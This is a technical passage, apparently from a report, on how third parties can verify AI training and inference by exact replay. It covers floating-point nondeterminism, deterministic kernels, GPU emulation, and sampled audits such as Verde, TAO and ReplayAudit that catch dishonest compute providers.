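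- **The inputs match but the outputs differ.** The referee gets the inputs from the Provers and runs the operation.

The referee only has to run part of the model in the last case. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. The largest operation in most language models, a matrix multiplication, can be split into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop should be able to handle one.

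Arun and colleagues measured the hashing times but calculated the storage, the repeated training and the referee's workload. The largest overhead is that two Provers must each do the whole job, which at least doubles the computation even if they never disagree.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a version that takes less compute, in which one Prover trains the model and a Verifier reruns a single randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. This is sampled replay with a way to settle disputes. It has the same weakness as other sampled replay, so Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job. The company says it already uses Verde in Judge, its system for verifying AI evaluations.

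### How RepOps fixes the order of operations

Verde works only if two honest Provers get exactly the same bits. If their chips round differently, the search will end at an operation that both performed correctly, and the referee will still blame one of them.

The main problem is that computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, gets 1,000.4 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics chips split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel, and different chips split them in different ways.

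RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Doing every calculation one at a time would be very slow, so RepOps fixes the order only where it affects the result. For example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices gives a million entries, and each entry is the sum of 1,000 products. The entries don't depend on each other, so a chip can calculate many of them at once. Within each entry, RepOps adds the products one by one, from first to last.

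The original library ran on single Nvidia chips. To train Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended it to ordinary processors and Apple's graphics chips, which meant dealing with several other differences:

- Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. RepOps always uses two.
- Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same.
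- RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so every chip gets the same numbers.

They also had to set a fixed order for combining the 48 chips' gradients. An auditor with one machine can then compute each chip's share in turn and add the results in the same order.

### The slowdown

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with standard PyTorch on single Nvidia chips, using 32-bit numbers. The table shows how much extra time RepOps took.

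| Model and task | T4 chip | A100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), inference | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion), inference | 218% | 58% |
| Llama (1 billion), training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion), inference | not tested | 98% |
| Llama (8 billion), fine-tuning | not tested | 126% |

The best training result, 67%, is for a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100. The slowdown was much larger for Open-1B, where RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on a machine with eight H100 chips when both used 16-bit numbers. I suspect this is partly because the earlier test used 32-bit numbers, which benefit less from the fast matrix circuits in Nvidia's chips.

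Donaghy and colleagues reduced the speed gap by training with 8-bit whole numbers, but RepOps was still 6.8 times slower than 16-bit PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six.

These figures leave out hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing on, as in the real run, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than the 1,136,000 PyTorch processed without hashing. The training took about 28 days, and PyTorch could have done it in about four. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the added time by hashing on the graphics chips.

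Using 8-bit numbers also seems to have made the model slightly worse. By the end of training, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch model trained on the same data.

### Disputes that allow for rounding

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids this slowdown by accepting small differences between results. It measures how much honest results for each operation vary across four types of Nvidia chip, and a Verifier starts a dispute only if its result differs from the Prover's by more than that. The Prover runs ordinary PyTorch software, and the system adds 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

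The parties then search the computation graph for the operation that caused the mismatch. This takes about 11 rounds if they split the graph in two each time, and about three if they split it into 12 or more parts.

The last step is harder than in Verde, because the referee's own result may differ slightly from an honest Prover's. The referee could use a theoretical limit on rounding error, which is easy to calculate, but for language models this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the differences Yao and colleagues measured. When they attacked Qwen3-8B with changes small enough to stay within the theoretical limit, they altered the model's predicted token in up to 2.4% of attempts. None of their attacks worked within the measured limits.

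If the theoretical limit is too loose to settle the dispute, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the Prover's result falls within the measured limits. TAO avoids the overhead of exact arithmetic, but these votes are reliable only if most of the committee is honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest Prover.

Yao and colleagues tested TAO on inference. Training is harder because small differences grow from step to step. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh use the verification game for training and handle this problem by recording some of the Prover's rounding decisions.

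### What the verdict leaves open

These protocols can show a third party whose computation was wrong, and where, but not whether the error was deliberate.

An honest Prover may still lose a dispute. Suppose a chip briefly malfunctions during training and the Prover commits to the result without noticing. When the Prover reruns the disputed steps, the chip works properly and the new hashes don't lead to the result it committed to. The Prover now knows it made a mistake, but it is still bound by its commitment and loses. It would also lose if a power cut made it miss a deadline.

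The verdict doesn't show how much of the computation was wrong, because the search stops once it finds one bad operation. A single glitch and a run full of falsified steps could lead to the same verdict.

Wrong verdicts matter when setting penalties, because honest Provers will sometimes have to pay. In Yao and colleagues' model, an honest Prover will only take a job if the payment covers the cost of the work plus the expected cost of wrong verdicts. If one honest job in 10,000 leads to a wrong verdict and the penalty is $100,000, that adds $10 to the price of every job.

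## Measurements of why identical runs give different numbers

The 32-bit numbers common in AI cause the same rounding problem as the four-digit numbers in the earlier example. The format has room for every whole number up to about 16.8 million, but around 100 million it has room only for every eighth one. Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore gives 10⁸ again, and the order matters:

- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

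Floating-point addition is non-associative, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. All were within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero, but an equality check fails on any difference, however small.

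A Verifier can replay a computation despite rounding, because the same additions in the same order always round the same way. Replay can fail if something changes the order and nobody records the change.

### How parallel chips change the order

Even a single graphics chip can split a sum between its processors in different ways, because its software adapts to the amount of work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with two processors adding a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only row, each processor adds two of the numbers and the chip combines the results: (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor can add whole rows by itself, from left to right: ((a + b) + c) + d.

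Suppose the row is 1, 10⁸, −10⁸, 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 1. (The right answer is 2.)

For a language model, the rows belong to different requests in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. So the answer a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

The chip's circuits also affect the order of addition. Nvidia's chips have circuits called tensor cores that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. Badash and colleagues, who built *Hawkeye*, found that tensor cores in the Ampere generation add eight products to the running total and then another eight, while those in the newer Hopper generation add all sixteen at once. The two generations also keep a different number of digits while they add.

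In one example, the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. This is slightly puzzling, since the same paper found that the two chips' tensor cores have the same structure. Perhaps the software used a different routine on each chip.

Software can change the order of the arithmetic even when the model is unchanged. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum* that some programs time several versions of a routine and keep the fastest, so two runs may use different versions. A driver update can also change the bits, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), because the driver sometimes finishes compiling a program when loading it. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that software on ordinary processors checks which features a processor has and picks a routine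 to suit, so the order varies between machines.

### Races and repeatable differences

These differences are all repeatable, but differences caused by a race are not. A race occurs when many parallel threads have to add their results to a single number in memory. An instruction called an atomic add ensures that every result is included, but it doesn't control the order in which they are added. The order depends on which threads finish first, which varies with things like memory traffic and the chip's temperature. The same program can therefore give different bits each time it runs on the same chip, and a Prover can't prevent this by recording its settings.

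Thinking Machines Lab argued that races mostly don't explain the variation in language models' answers, though many people blamed them, because a model usually does no atomic adds when it produces an answer. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same bits every time. It then multiplied the first row of a matrix alone and as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in a calculation that added products of up to about a million. Repeating the comparison would give the same discrepancy.

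Races do still occur, particularly in training. Hardware that fixes the order in which operations run can avoid them. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one such chip, made by Groq, for inference.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much batch size matters in practice by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The temperature was zero, meaning the model always picks the most likely next token, so in theory all 1,000 answers should have been identical.

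The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose, and from then on it was continuing a different text.

To fix this, the company rewrote the model's kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, to make them batch-invariant. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result however many other requests are in the batch. The company had to change the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model looks back at earlier tokens.

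The matrix kernel now splits its work the same way for every batch size, even when another way would be faster. Attention is harder because the text gets longer as the model writes, and a chip has to split long texts between processors to stay fast. The usual method is to choose a number of pieces and divide the text equally, for example into four pieces of 250 tokens. The new kernel fixes the piece size, so 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries then stay in the same place however much work the chip has.

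With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the kernels were slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel.

This experiment was one company's demonstration and changed several kernels. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran a cleaner comparison that changed only batch invariance, by then a standard option in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Eight senders submitted 70 prompts at the same time to one server running Gemma 4 31B. Repeated outputs differed on 58 of the 70 prompts when batch invariance was off. Turning it on eliminated the differences and made the run take 18% longer.

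Suzuki also tested 14 commercial services, and each gave varying answers to at least one prompt. This is weaker evidence about rounding, because eight of the services didn't accept a temperature of zero and so picked tokens partly at random, and outsiders can't see what hardware or software a service uses.

### Exact results from ordinary inference software

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size. In June 2026, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead left the software unchanged and recorded what affects the result.

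The experiments used unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers, another widely used library, with no determinism settings switched on. Cankaya repeatedly ran the same prompts, typically 10,000 tokens long, and compared the numbers behind the answers, including the log-probabilities (the model's scores for possible next tokens) and, in Transformers, some of the values inside the model. This is a much stricter test than comparing only the text, because many rounding differences are too small to change a word.

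Cankaya held these conditions fixed:

- the model of chip
- the versions of all the software, including the attention routine
- the number format of the weights and the kernel that reads it
- the way the software split each layer across several chips
- the batch size

The results were then identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same chip model, including A100s from two cloud companies. A Verifier therefore needs the same chip model, but not the Prover's own machine.

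Cankaya then changed some of the conditions to see which ones mattered.

| What changed | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| The physical card, with the same chip model | None |
| Spreading the layers over one, two or four chips | None |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, from version 12.8 to 12.9 | None on A100 chips |
| CUDA, from version 11.8 to 12.1 | Differences of 1–5% inside the model |
| What the other requests in the batch said | None |
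| How many other requests were in the batch | Usually changed them |

The only true nondeterminism came from certain models with integer weights. Developers often compress weights into small whole numbers to save memory, and a kernel has to convert them back before use. One of vLLM's conversion kernels used atomic adds. Cankaya confirmed that this was the cause by testing a compressed version of Qwen 3 8B, which gave different numbers each time with this kernel but identical numbers with another kernel, Marlin. So a Prover could usually avoid the problem by choosing another kernel.

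Because the batch size usually affects the numbers, an exact check can often expose unreported requests that a Prover has added to a batch. But it can miss them, because the batch size made no difference when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same bits when it was generating text. Cankaya acknowledges that batch-invariant kernels would hide the batch size completely, and suggests that a Prover could be required to use kernels that reveal it.

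### Copying a chip's arithmetic in software

A Verifier might not have the Prover's kind of chip, or might not trust any chip from the Prover's supplier. It could instead write software that imitates the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. This is difficult because Nvidia doesn't publish all the details of how its tensor cores add.

Badash and colleagues worked out the order in which a chip adds products by testing it from outside. They made one group of products huge, with values that cancel out, and made all the others tiny. If the chip adds up the group by itself first, the huge numbers cancel before the chip adds any tiny ones to them, and the total is the same as if the group had been zero. If the chip adds a tiny number to a huge one first, the tiny number is lost in rounding and the total changes. Repeating this for every possible group showed which numbers the chip adds together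 at each stage. Other tests showed how it rounds.

Badash and colleagues' simulator, Hawkeye, covers three generations of Nvidia chip and three number formats. Its results matched the chips' exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and it also reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. They left whole models, which also contain operations such as attention, to future work.

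Cankaya's emulator goes further by imitating not just the tensor cores but also the circuits that approximate exponentials and square roots, for which Cankaya recorded the chip's real outputs. It also adds results in the same order as each kernel, and rounds once instead of twice where Nvidia's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition.

Cankaya compared the emulator with real chips on Qwen 3 4B, a small language model with 36 blocks, each made up of an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part matched on all four chip models tested, and the attention part matched on all 71 million values compared at a length of 4,000 tokens. The emulator also reproduced a full forward pass, from the input text through all 36 blocks to the scores for the next token. This is the strongest evidence so far that a Verifier could check a Prover's inference exactly without owning the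 Prover's hardware.

However, the emulator covers only inference on Nvidia chips, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya got repeatable results from several mixture-of-experts models on real chips, and argues that emulating them would need no new kinds of arithmetic. There is also a gap on Hopper chips, where Nvidia's software sometimes handles short prompts with proprietary kernels whose order of addition nobody has yet worked out.

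Speed may be a larger problem. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active weights would take about three server processors, or at least 30 after allowing for the extra work of emulation. That many checks would give a 96% chance of catching a Prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. The figure of 30 assumes that each processor manages about 1.6 trillion operations per second during emulation. Hawkeye took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple processor, which is 2.7 billion operations per second, or about 600 times slower than Cankaya assumes. At that speed, checking one sequence of 6,000 tokens would take a processor five days.

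Hawkeye's code isn't optimised, and a large server processor is faster than Apple's, so the real figure probably lies in between. Nobody has measured it yet, so the claim that emulation takes little enough compute for routine checks is unproven. A Verifier with the right chips could run the checks on them instead of emulating them.

### Four ways to keep the numbers the same

Several groups have tried to make results repeatable at a lower cost than Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, or on a wider range of machines.

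The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels varies a lot between tests, which used different models, chips and workloads. Thinking Machines Lab reported that its matrix kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's own. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured the same kernels on another chip with matrices from a Llama model, and found a loss of 63% at peak speed. In tests of whole systems, they found that SGLang, a rival to vLLM, processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second in deterministic mode. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% in vLLM with much larger models. Suzuki's 18% is at the low end.

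Another drawback of deterministic mode is that it slows down every request in the batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and switched the mode on for just one of them, the server's total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

**Checking and rolling back.** Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research based LLM-42 on the observation that rounding rarely changes the next token. The model generates tokens at full speed with ordinary kernels. Every so often, the system runs the latest tokens through the model again in a window of fixed size, so that the order of additions is always the same. If this check reproduces the first of three new tokens but not the second, the system keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the check, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the values that the model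 has stored for earlier tokens and reuses, because small differences in them could affect later tokens.

The user sees only tokens that have passed the check, and requests that don't need repeatable answers can skip it. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below normal.

LLM-42 does less well when every request needs checking. Gond and colleagues found that it had to redo at most 11% of tokens with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on other models, it rejected 18% of tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% from a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest that in the mixture-of-experts model a tiny difference can send a token to different experts, which changes the calculation itself. In their test, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when all requests needed repeatable answers, whereas Gond and colleagues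 had found it faster in seven of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but they also tested larger models, which are closer to those a regulator would care about.

The CoRun system uses padding to keep the batch size constant. Most ordinary kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun first processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in a batch with a fixed number of places, such as 256, and fills any empty places with dummy tokens.

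CoRun processed 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In one comparison, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19 milliseconds with the standard software, 33 with CoRun and 88 with batch-invariant kernels. Padding wastes computation when few people are using the model. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch was padded to more than 64 places. CoRun therefore suits large jobs such as evaluations better than a chat service with changing traffic.

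To check that the results were repeatable, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first individually and then together. The text and the exact log-probabilities all matched. Each answer had at most eight tokens. That is probably too few to check repeatability from the text alone, since the Feynman answers didn't diverge until the 103rd token, but rounding differences show up much sooner in the log-probabilities.

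**Correct rounding and a fixed order.** The systems above all assume that the chip stays the same. RepDL (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), a library from Microsoft Research, is meant to produce identical bits on different hardware, in training as well as inference. It requires every basic operation to return the representable number closest to the true answer, so chips can't differ in how they approximate, say, an exponential. It also requires every sum to follow the same order on every machine. RepOps, the library behind Open-1B, also fixes the order. Rhyner and colleagues list no reported slowdown for RepDL in their comparison of methods. According to its project page, RepDL is for academic and non-production use.

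Rhyner and colleagues keep the order of addition from affecting the result by computing sums exactly. If a sum never needs rounding, every order gives the same answer. New chips can train models with 4-bit numbers, whose products have so few digits that a 32-bit total can often hold the exact sum. In their test, 99.2% of the matrix results were exact. Their system, CertiSum, looks for results it can guarantee are exact and recomputes the rest with a slower method.

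The table converts the reported figures into extra running time, compared with the same software without the guarantee.

| Method | What it holds constant | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | The order of additions at any batch size | 18% (Suzuki); 32–56% (Gond and colleagues); 62% (Thinking Machines Lab); up to 285% (Zhao and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | The size of the checking window | 2% if one request in 11 needs it; much more if all do |
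| CoRun | The batch size | About 70% for one step with 32 requests |
| RepDL | Rounding and order on all hardware | Not reported |
| CertiSum | The exact value of each sum | 12–61% for training with larger inputs |

For checks by an outside party, Cankaya's approach may add less overhead than any of these, since the Prover only has to record one extra number, the batch size, each time the model runs. The Verifier then has to recreate the run's conditions, which seems worthwhile when it replays only a small sample.

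### Deterministic modes that still vary

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang's mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. A Prover might reasonably assume that turning on one of these modes makes its results repeatable.

In September 2026, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that this isn't always true. They tested both programs on one Nvidia H200 chip and compared every bit of the scores for the next token. Besides the batch, they varied three things that a server changes to save time:

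- **Chunking.** A server may read a long prompt in one go or in pieces.
- **Reading or writing.** The model may process a token as part of a prompt or just after generating it.
- **Reuse.** If two requests begin with the same text, the server may keep its work on the first and use it for the second.

With the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed them all with one attention routine, but with the other routine, only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading and writing matched.

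With Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every kind, whichever attention routine they used. The best of the four set-ups matched on 256 of 296 batch comparisons. vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched on none of the 90 chunking comparisons. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to a routine that works differently depending on the length of the longest text in the batch. A long request can therefore change the results for a short one in the same batch, even if the number of requests stays the same.

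They don't consider these differences bugs, because the developers had promised only that certain conditions wouldn't affect the results. Suzuki's identical results don't contradict these findings, since Suzuki tested a different Gemma model and compared the text of the answers, which can stay the same while the underlying scores change.

A Verifier already has the Prover's answer, so the quickest way to check it is to feed in the whole text and read off the scores for every token at once. Gond and colleagues say that processing tokens this way is typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than generating them one by one. But if the software gives different bits when reading text than when writing it, an honest Prover fails a check that requires an exact match. The Verifier then has to repeat the slower token-by-token process or use a tolerance check instead.

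Qin and colleagues wrote their own program, also called Vosti, which chooses its kernels before it starts and never changes them in response to traffic. They wrote a computer-checked proof that the program's scheduling and stored work can't affect a request's scores, and used a separate tool to check the kernels. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and runs on only one chip.

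The proof also relies on assumptions, for example that the compiler translates the kernels correctly. It shows only that the results are repeatable. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would meet their definition of determinism.

### Large clusters and long training runs

Nearly all of these experiments ran a finished model on one or a few chips. Training may use thousands of chips for months, and there are reasons to expect its results to be harder to reproduce.

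In training, each chip computes part of the gradient, and the communication software adds the parts in an order that can depend on the number of chips, message size and network layout. Rhyner and colleagues got the same bits when they repeated a training run on two chips, but different results when they trained the same model on four. Lower-precision number formats made this worse. Before training began, the change from two chips to four altered 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a chip breaks during a long run and the developer continues with fewer, the order can change. A Verifier would need to know when that happened and how the work was divided before and after.

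Races are also more common in training. Cankaya points to atomic adds in a widely used kernel that calculates attention gradients, and in some normalisation kernels. Developers can avoid atomic adds, but this may require more computation. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a version of the attention calculation without them that does 40% more arithmetic.

CertiSum is the broadest of these tests for training. It gave identical bits on AMD and Nvidia chips, and on AMD chips it did so however Rhyner and colleagues divided the work. But each run lasted only 200 steps. If a fault occurs independently at each step, 200 steps without one imply with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about 1.5% of steps, which doesn't rule out a fault that affects one step in 10,000.

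A fault that rare would still occur about eight times in a run of 80,957 steps, the length of Donaghy and colleagues' Open-1B run. A Verifier that replayed 300 segments of 100 steps each, or 30,000 steps in total, would expect about three mismatches even if the Prover were honest and the Verifier's own machines worked perfectly.

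## Experiments that replay parts of a training run

A Verifier that replays training must either accept small rounding differences between its result and the Prover's, or remove them so that an honest replay matches exactly. Since 2021, researchers have tried both approaches on real training runs, for models ranging from classifiers with about a hundred thousand weights to a language model with 1.6 billion.

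### Early checks that allowed for drift

Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021. The Prover saves checkpoints as it trains and records which data it used between them. The Verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints, giving priority to those in which the weights changed most. It reruns each chosen interval and measures the distance between the weights it gets and the recorded ones. If a model has three weights and the differences are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002, the distance is √(0.001² + 0.002² + 0.002²) = 0.003. The Verifier accepts the interval if the distance is below a set limit.

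The Prover has to store a lot of checkpoints. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, put the storage at 2.78 gigabytes per checkpoint for GPT-2, a language model with about 117 million parameters. Saving checkpoints less often takes less space, but it lets rounding differences grow over more steps. An honest replay ends further from the recorded weights, so the Verifier has to set a looser limit.

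Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a way to check the training data without rerunning most of the training. A model tends to do slightly better on text it has just seen, and this effect fades as training continues. If a Prover claims that it trained on a certain batch just before saving a checkpoint, the checkpoint should do unusually well on that batch, and the effect should be missing if the Prover never used it. The Prover also has to commit to its random seed in advance.

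Choi and colleagues tested their checks on small language models, including GPT-2, and reported catching many kinds of false record, including every attack on Proof-of-Learning published by then. But the checks depend on models temporarily overfitting to recent data, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that this may not always happen. The checks also apply only to supervised learning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of examples.

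Later security analysis found that Proof-of-Learning's loose tolerances could lead a Verifier to accept training the Prover had not done honestly. Newer designs try to make cheating harder, either by eliminating the drift that occurs when honest training is replayed or by finding a measurement on which cheating produces a much larger difference than this drift does.

### Recording how the Prover rounded

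Srivastava and colleagues got different chips to produce identical weights without forcing them to add numbers in the same order. Both parties calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The 64-bit results usually differ between chips only in the last few digits, so the rounding removes the difference.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. For example, if the Prover's chip calculates 2.5001 and the Verifier's calculates 2.4999, rounding to whole numbers gives the Prover 3 and the Verifier 2. So the Prover keeps a log of which way it rounds. Here it records "up", and the Verifier rounds up to 3 as well.

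The Verifier should not always follow the Prover's rounding direction. If the Prover calculates 2.9999 and the Verifier calculates 3.0001, normal rounding gives both 3, but a Verifier told to round up would get 4. The Prover therefore records a direction only if its result is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise records "ignore".

They tested this on two tasks:

- training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch for 100 passes through 50,000 images
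- fine-tuning GPT-2 (training an existing model further) on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare

The Prover and Verifier used every combination of three types of Nvidia chip, and their model weights stayed identical throughout. When they rounded without sharing the log, the weights diverged.

The log is large. Each entry has one of three values, and five entries fit into a byte because 3⁵ = 243 and a byte can hold 256 values. After further compression, one step takes about 20 megabytes for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that Proof-of-Learning would need over 140 times as much storage for GPT-2, but this assumes that it saves a checkpoint at every step. The comparison is much less favourable for ResNet-50, because the log for one step takes up about as much space as the model's weights, which are about 92 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. The log for all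 78,200 steps would fill about 7.5 terabytes.

The Verifier needed almost none of the stored entries. For ResNet-50, it corrected its rounding about 25 times per step, out of roughly 456 million entries. When the parties rounded to fewer digits, the Verifier made no corrections in these tests. The Prover could avoid most of the storage if it could predict where the chips' results will differ, but nobody has found a reliable way to do that.

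Keeping the log made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the Prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the Verifier. The Verifier also has to repeat the entire run. If the results differ, the two parties use the verification game to find the disputed step.

The log gives the Prover a little freedom. A Prover that knows which chip the Verifier will use could choose how to round at the few points where the Verifier copies its rounding, and pick the resulting model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work, but they think this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because the Prover still has to use the agreed data and settings. Differences between chips also changed the final model much less than reordering the training data did.

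### Sealing the record and drawing steps at random

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues combined exact replay with random sampling in ReplayAudit, their system for checking outsourced fine-tuning. They tested it on a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, which makes the checkpoints much smaller. An audit has five stages:

1. **Agree.** Before training, the client and the Prover publish hashes of the original model and the dataset, along with the settings and the rule for choosing which steps to check.
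2. **Commit.** At every step, the Prover commits to a record of the batch, the training state, the loss and the size of the change to the weights. It saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
3. **Seal.** After the last step, the Prover publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all the records and a hash of the final weights.
4. **Draw.** The Verifier acknowledges the seal and only then draws the steps to check. The seed for the draw combines the seal with the next value from a public source of random numbers.
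5. **Replay.** For each step drawn, the Prover hands over the checkpoint before it and the batches in between. The Verifier reruns the steps and compares every result with the record.

If the Prover saves a checkpoint every five steps and the Verifier draws step 33, the Verifier loads the checkpoint from step 30 and replays steps 31, 32 and 33.

The design allows only one seal and fixes in advance which random value counts, so that the Prover can't prepare several seals, see which steps would be drawn with each, and submit the most convenient one. In the simpler working prototype, the Verifier generates the random numbers itself. This is enough for a client that does its own audit, but it wouldn't convince an outsider who suspects the client of choosing the steps.

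Xia and colleagues also tested commitments that left something out. Without a fingerprint of the settings, a Prover could replace the original model with another one; without the batch, it could train on other data; and without the checkpoint, it could forge the last stretch of the run.

In a full trial, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The Verifier drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed, but at step 35 the Prover had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085, so the Verifier rejected the run. By then it had replayed 34 steps in 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two violations.

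Other runs tested whether honest replays match. Xia and colleagues replayed 900 steps of Qwen2.5-7B, 900 of Llama 3.1 8B and 300 of Qwen2.5-14B, and all 2,100 matched to the last bit. If faults occur independently, this implies with 95% confidence that they affect fewer than about one step in 700. This is a much stronger result than CertiSum's 200-step runs could give. However, CertiSum matched results across chips from two makers, while here the Verifier used the same type of chip and the same software as the Prover.

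With this narrower requirement, exact reproduction adds much less overhead than it did for Open-1B. Deterministic kernels and recording made PyTorch-based training of the 7-billion-parameter model take 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the extra time came from the deterministic kernels, and the hashes and commitments added less than 1%.

### Choosing where to look

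ReplayAudit can sample unusual steps more heavily. The Verifier first ranks the steps by how unusual their reported losses and update sizes are. It then takes about 80% of its sample from the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest from all the steps it hasn't picked yet. The ranking is used only to choose which steps to replay, and whether a chosen step passes depends on its replay.

To measure whether this saves time, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps. They planted violations by quadrupling the learning rate (which scales the size of the updates) or skipping updates. For each case, they calculated how many steps the Verifier would have to draw for a 90% chance of picking at least one false step, and timed audits of that size.

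| False steps in the run | How many ranked in the top 15 | Draws needed, all steps equally likely | Draws needed, using the ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the wrong learning rate | 2 | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| 10 with the wrong learning rate | 5 | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The ranking helps when the false steps are among the most unusual. In the first case, ten of the 12 draws come from the 15 most unusual steps, two of which are false. The chance of missing both is (5/15) × (4/14), or about 9.5%, so these ten draws are nearly enough by themselves.

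None of the skipped updates stood out. The Verifier used 15 of its 46 draws on honest steps that looked unusual, leaving only 31 for the 85 steps that included all the false ones. The pattern was similar in tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, where nine of 15 wrong learning rates ranked in the top 15% of steps but only one of 15 skipped updates did.

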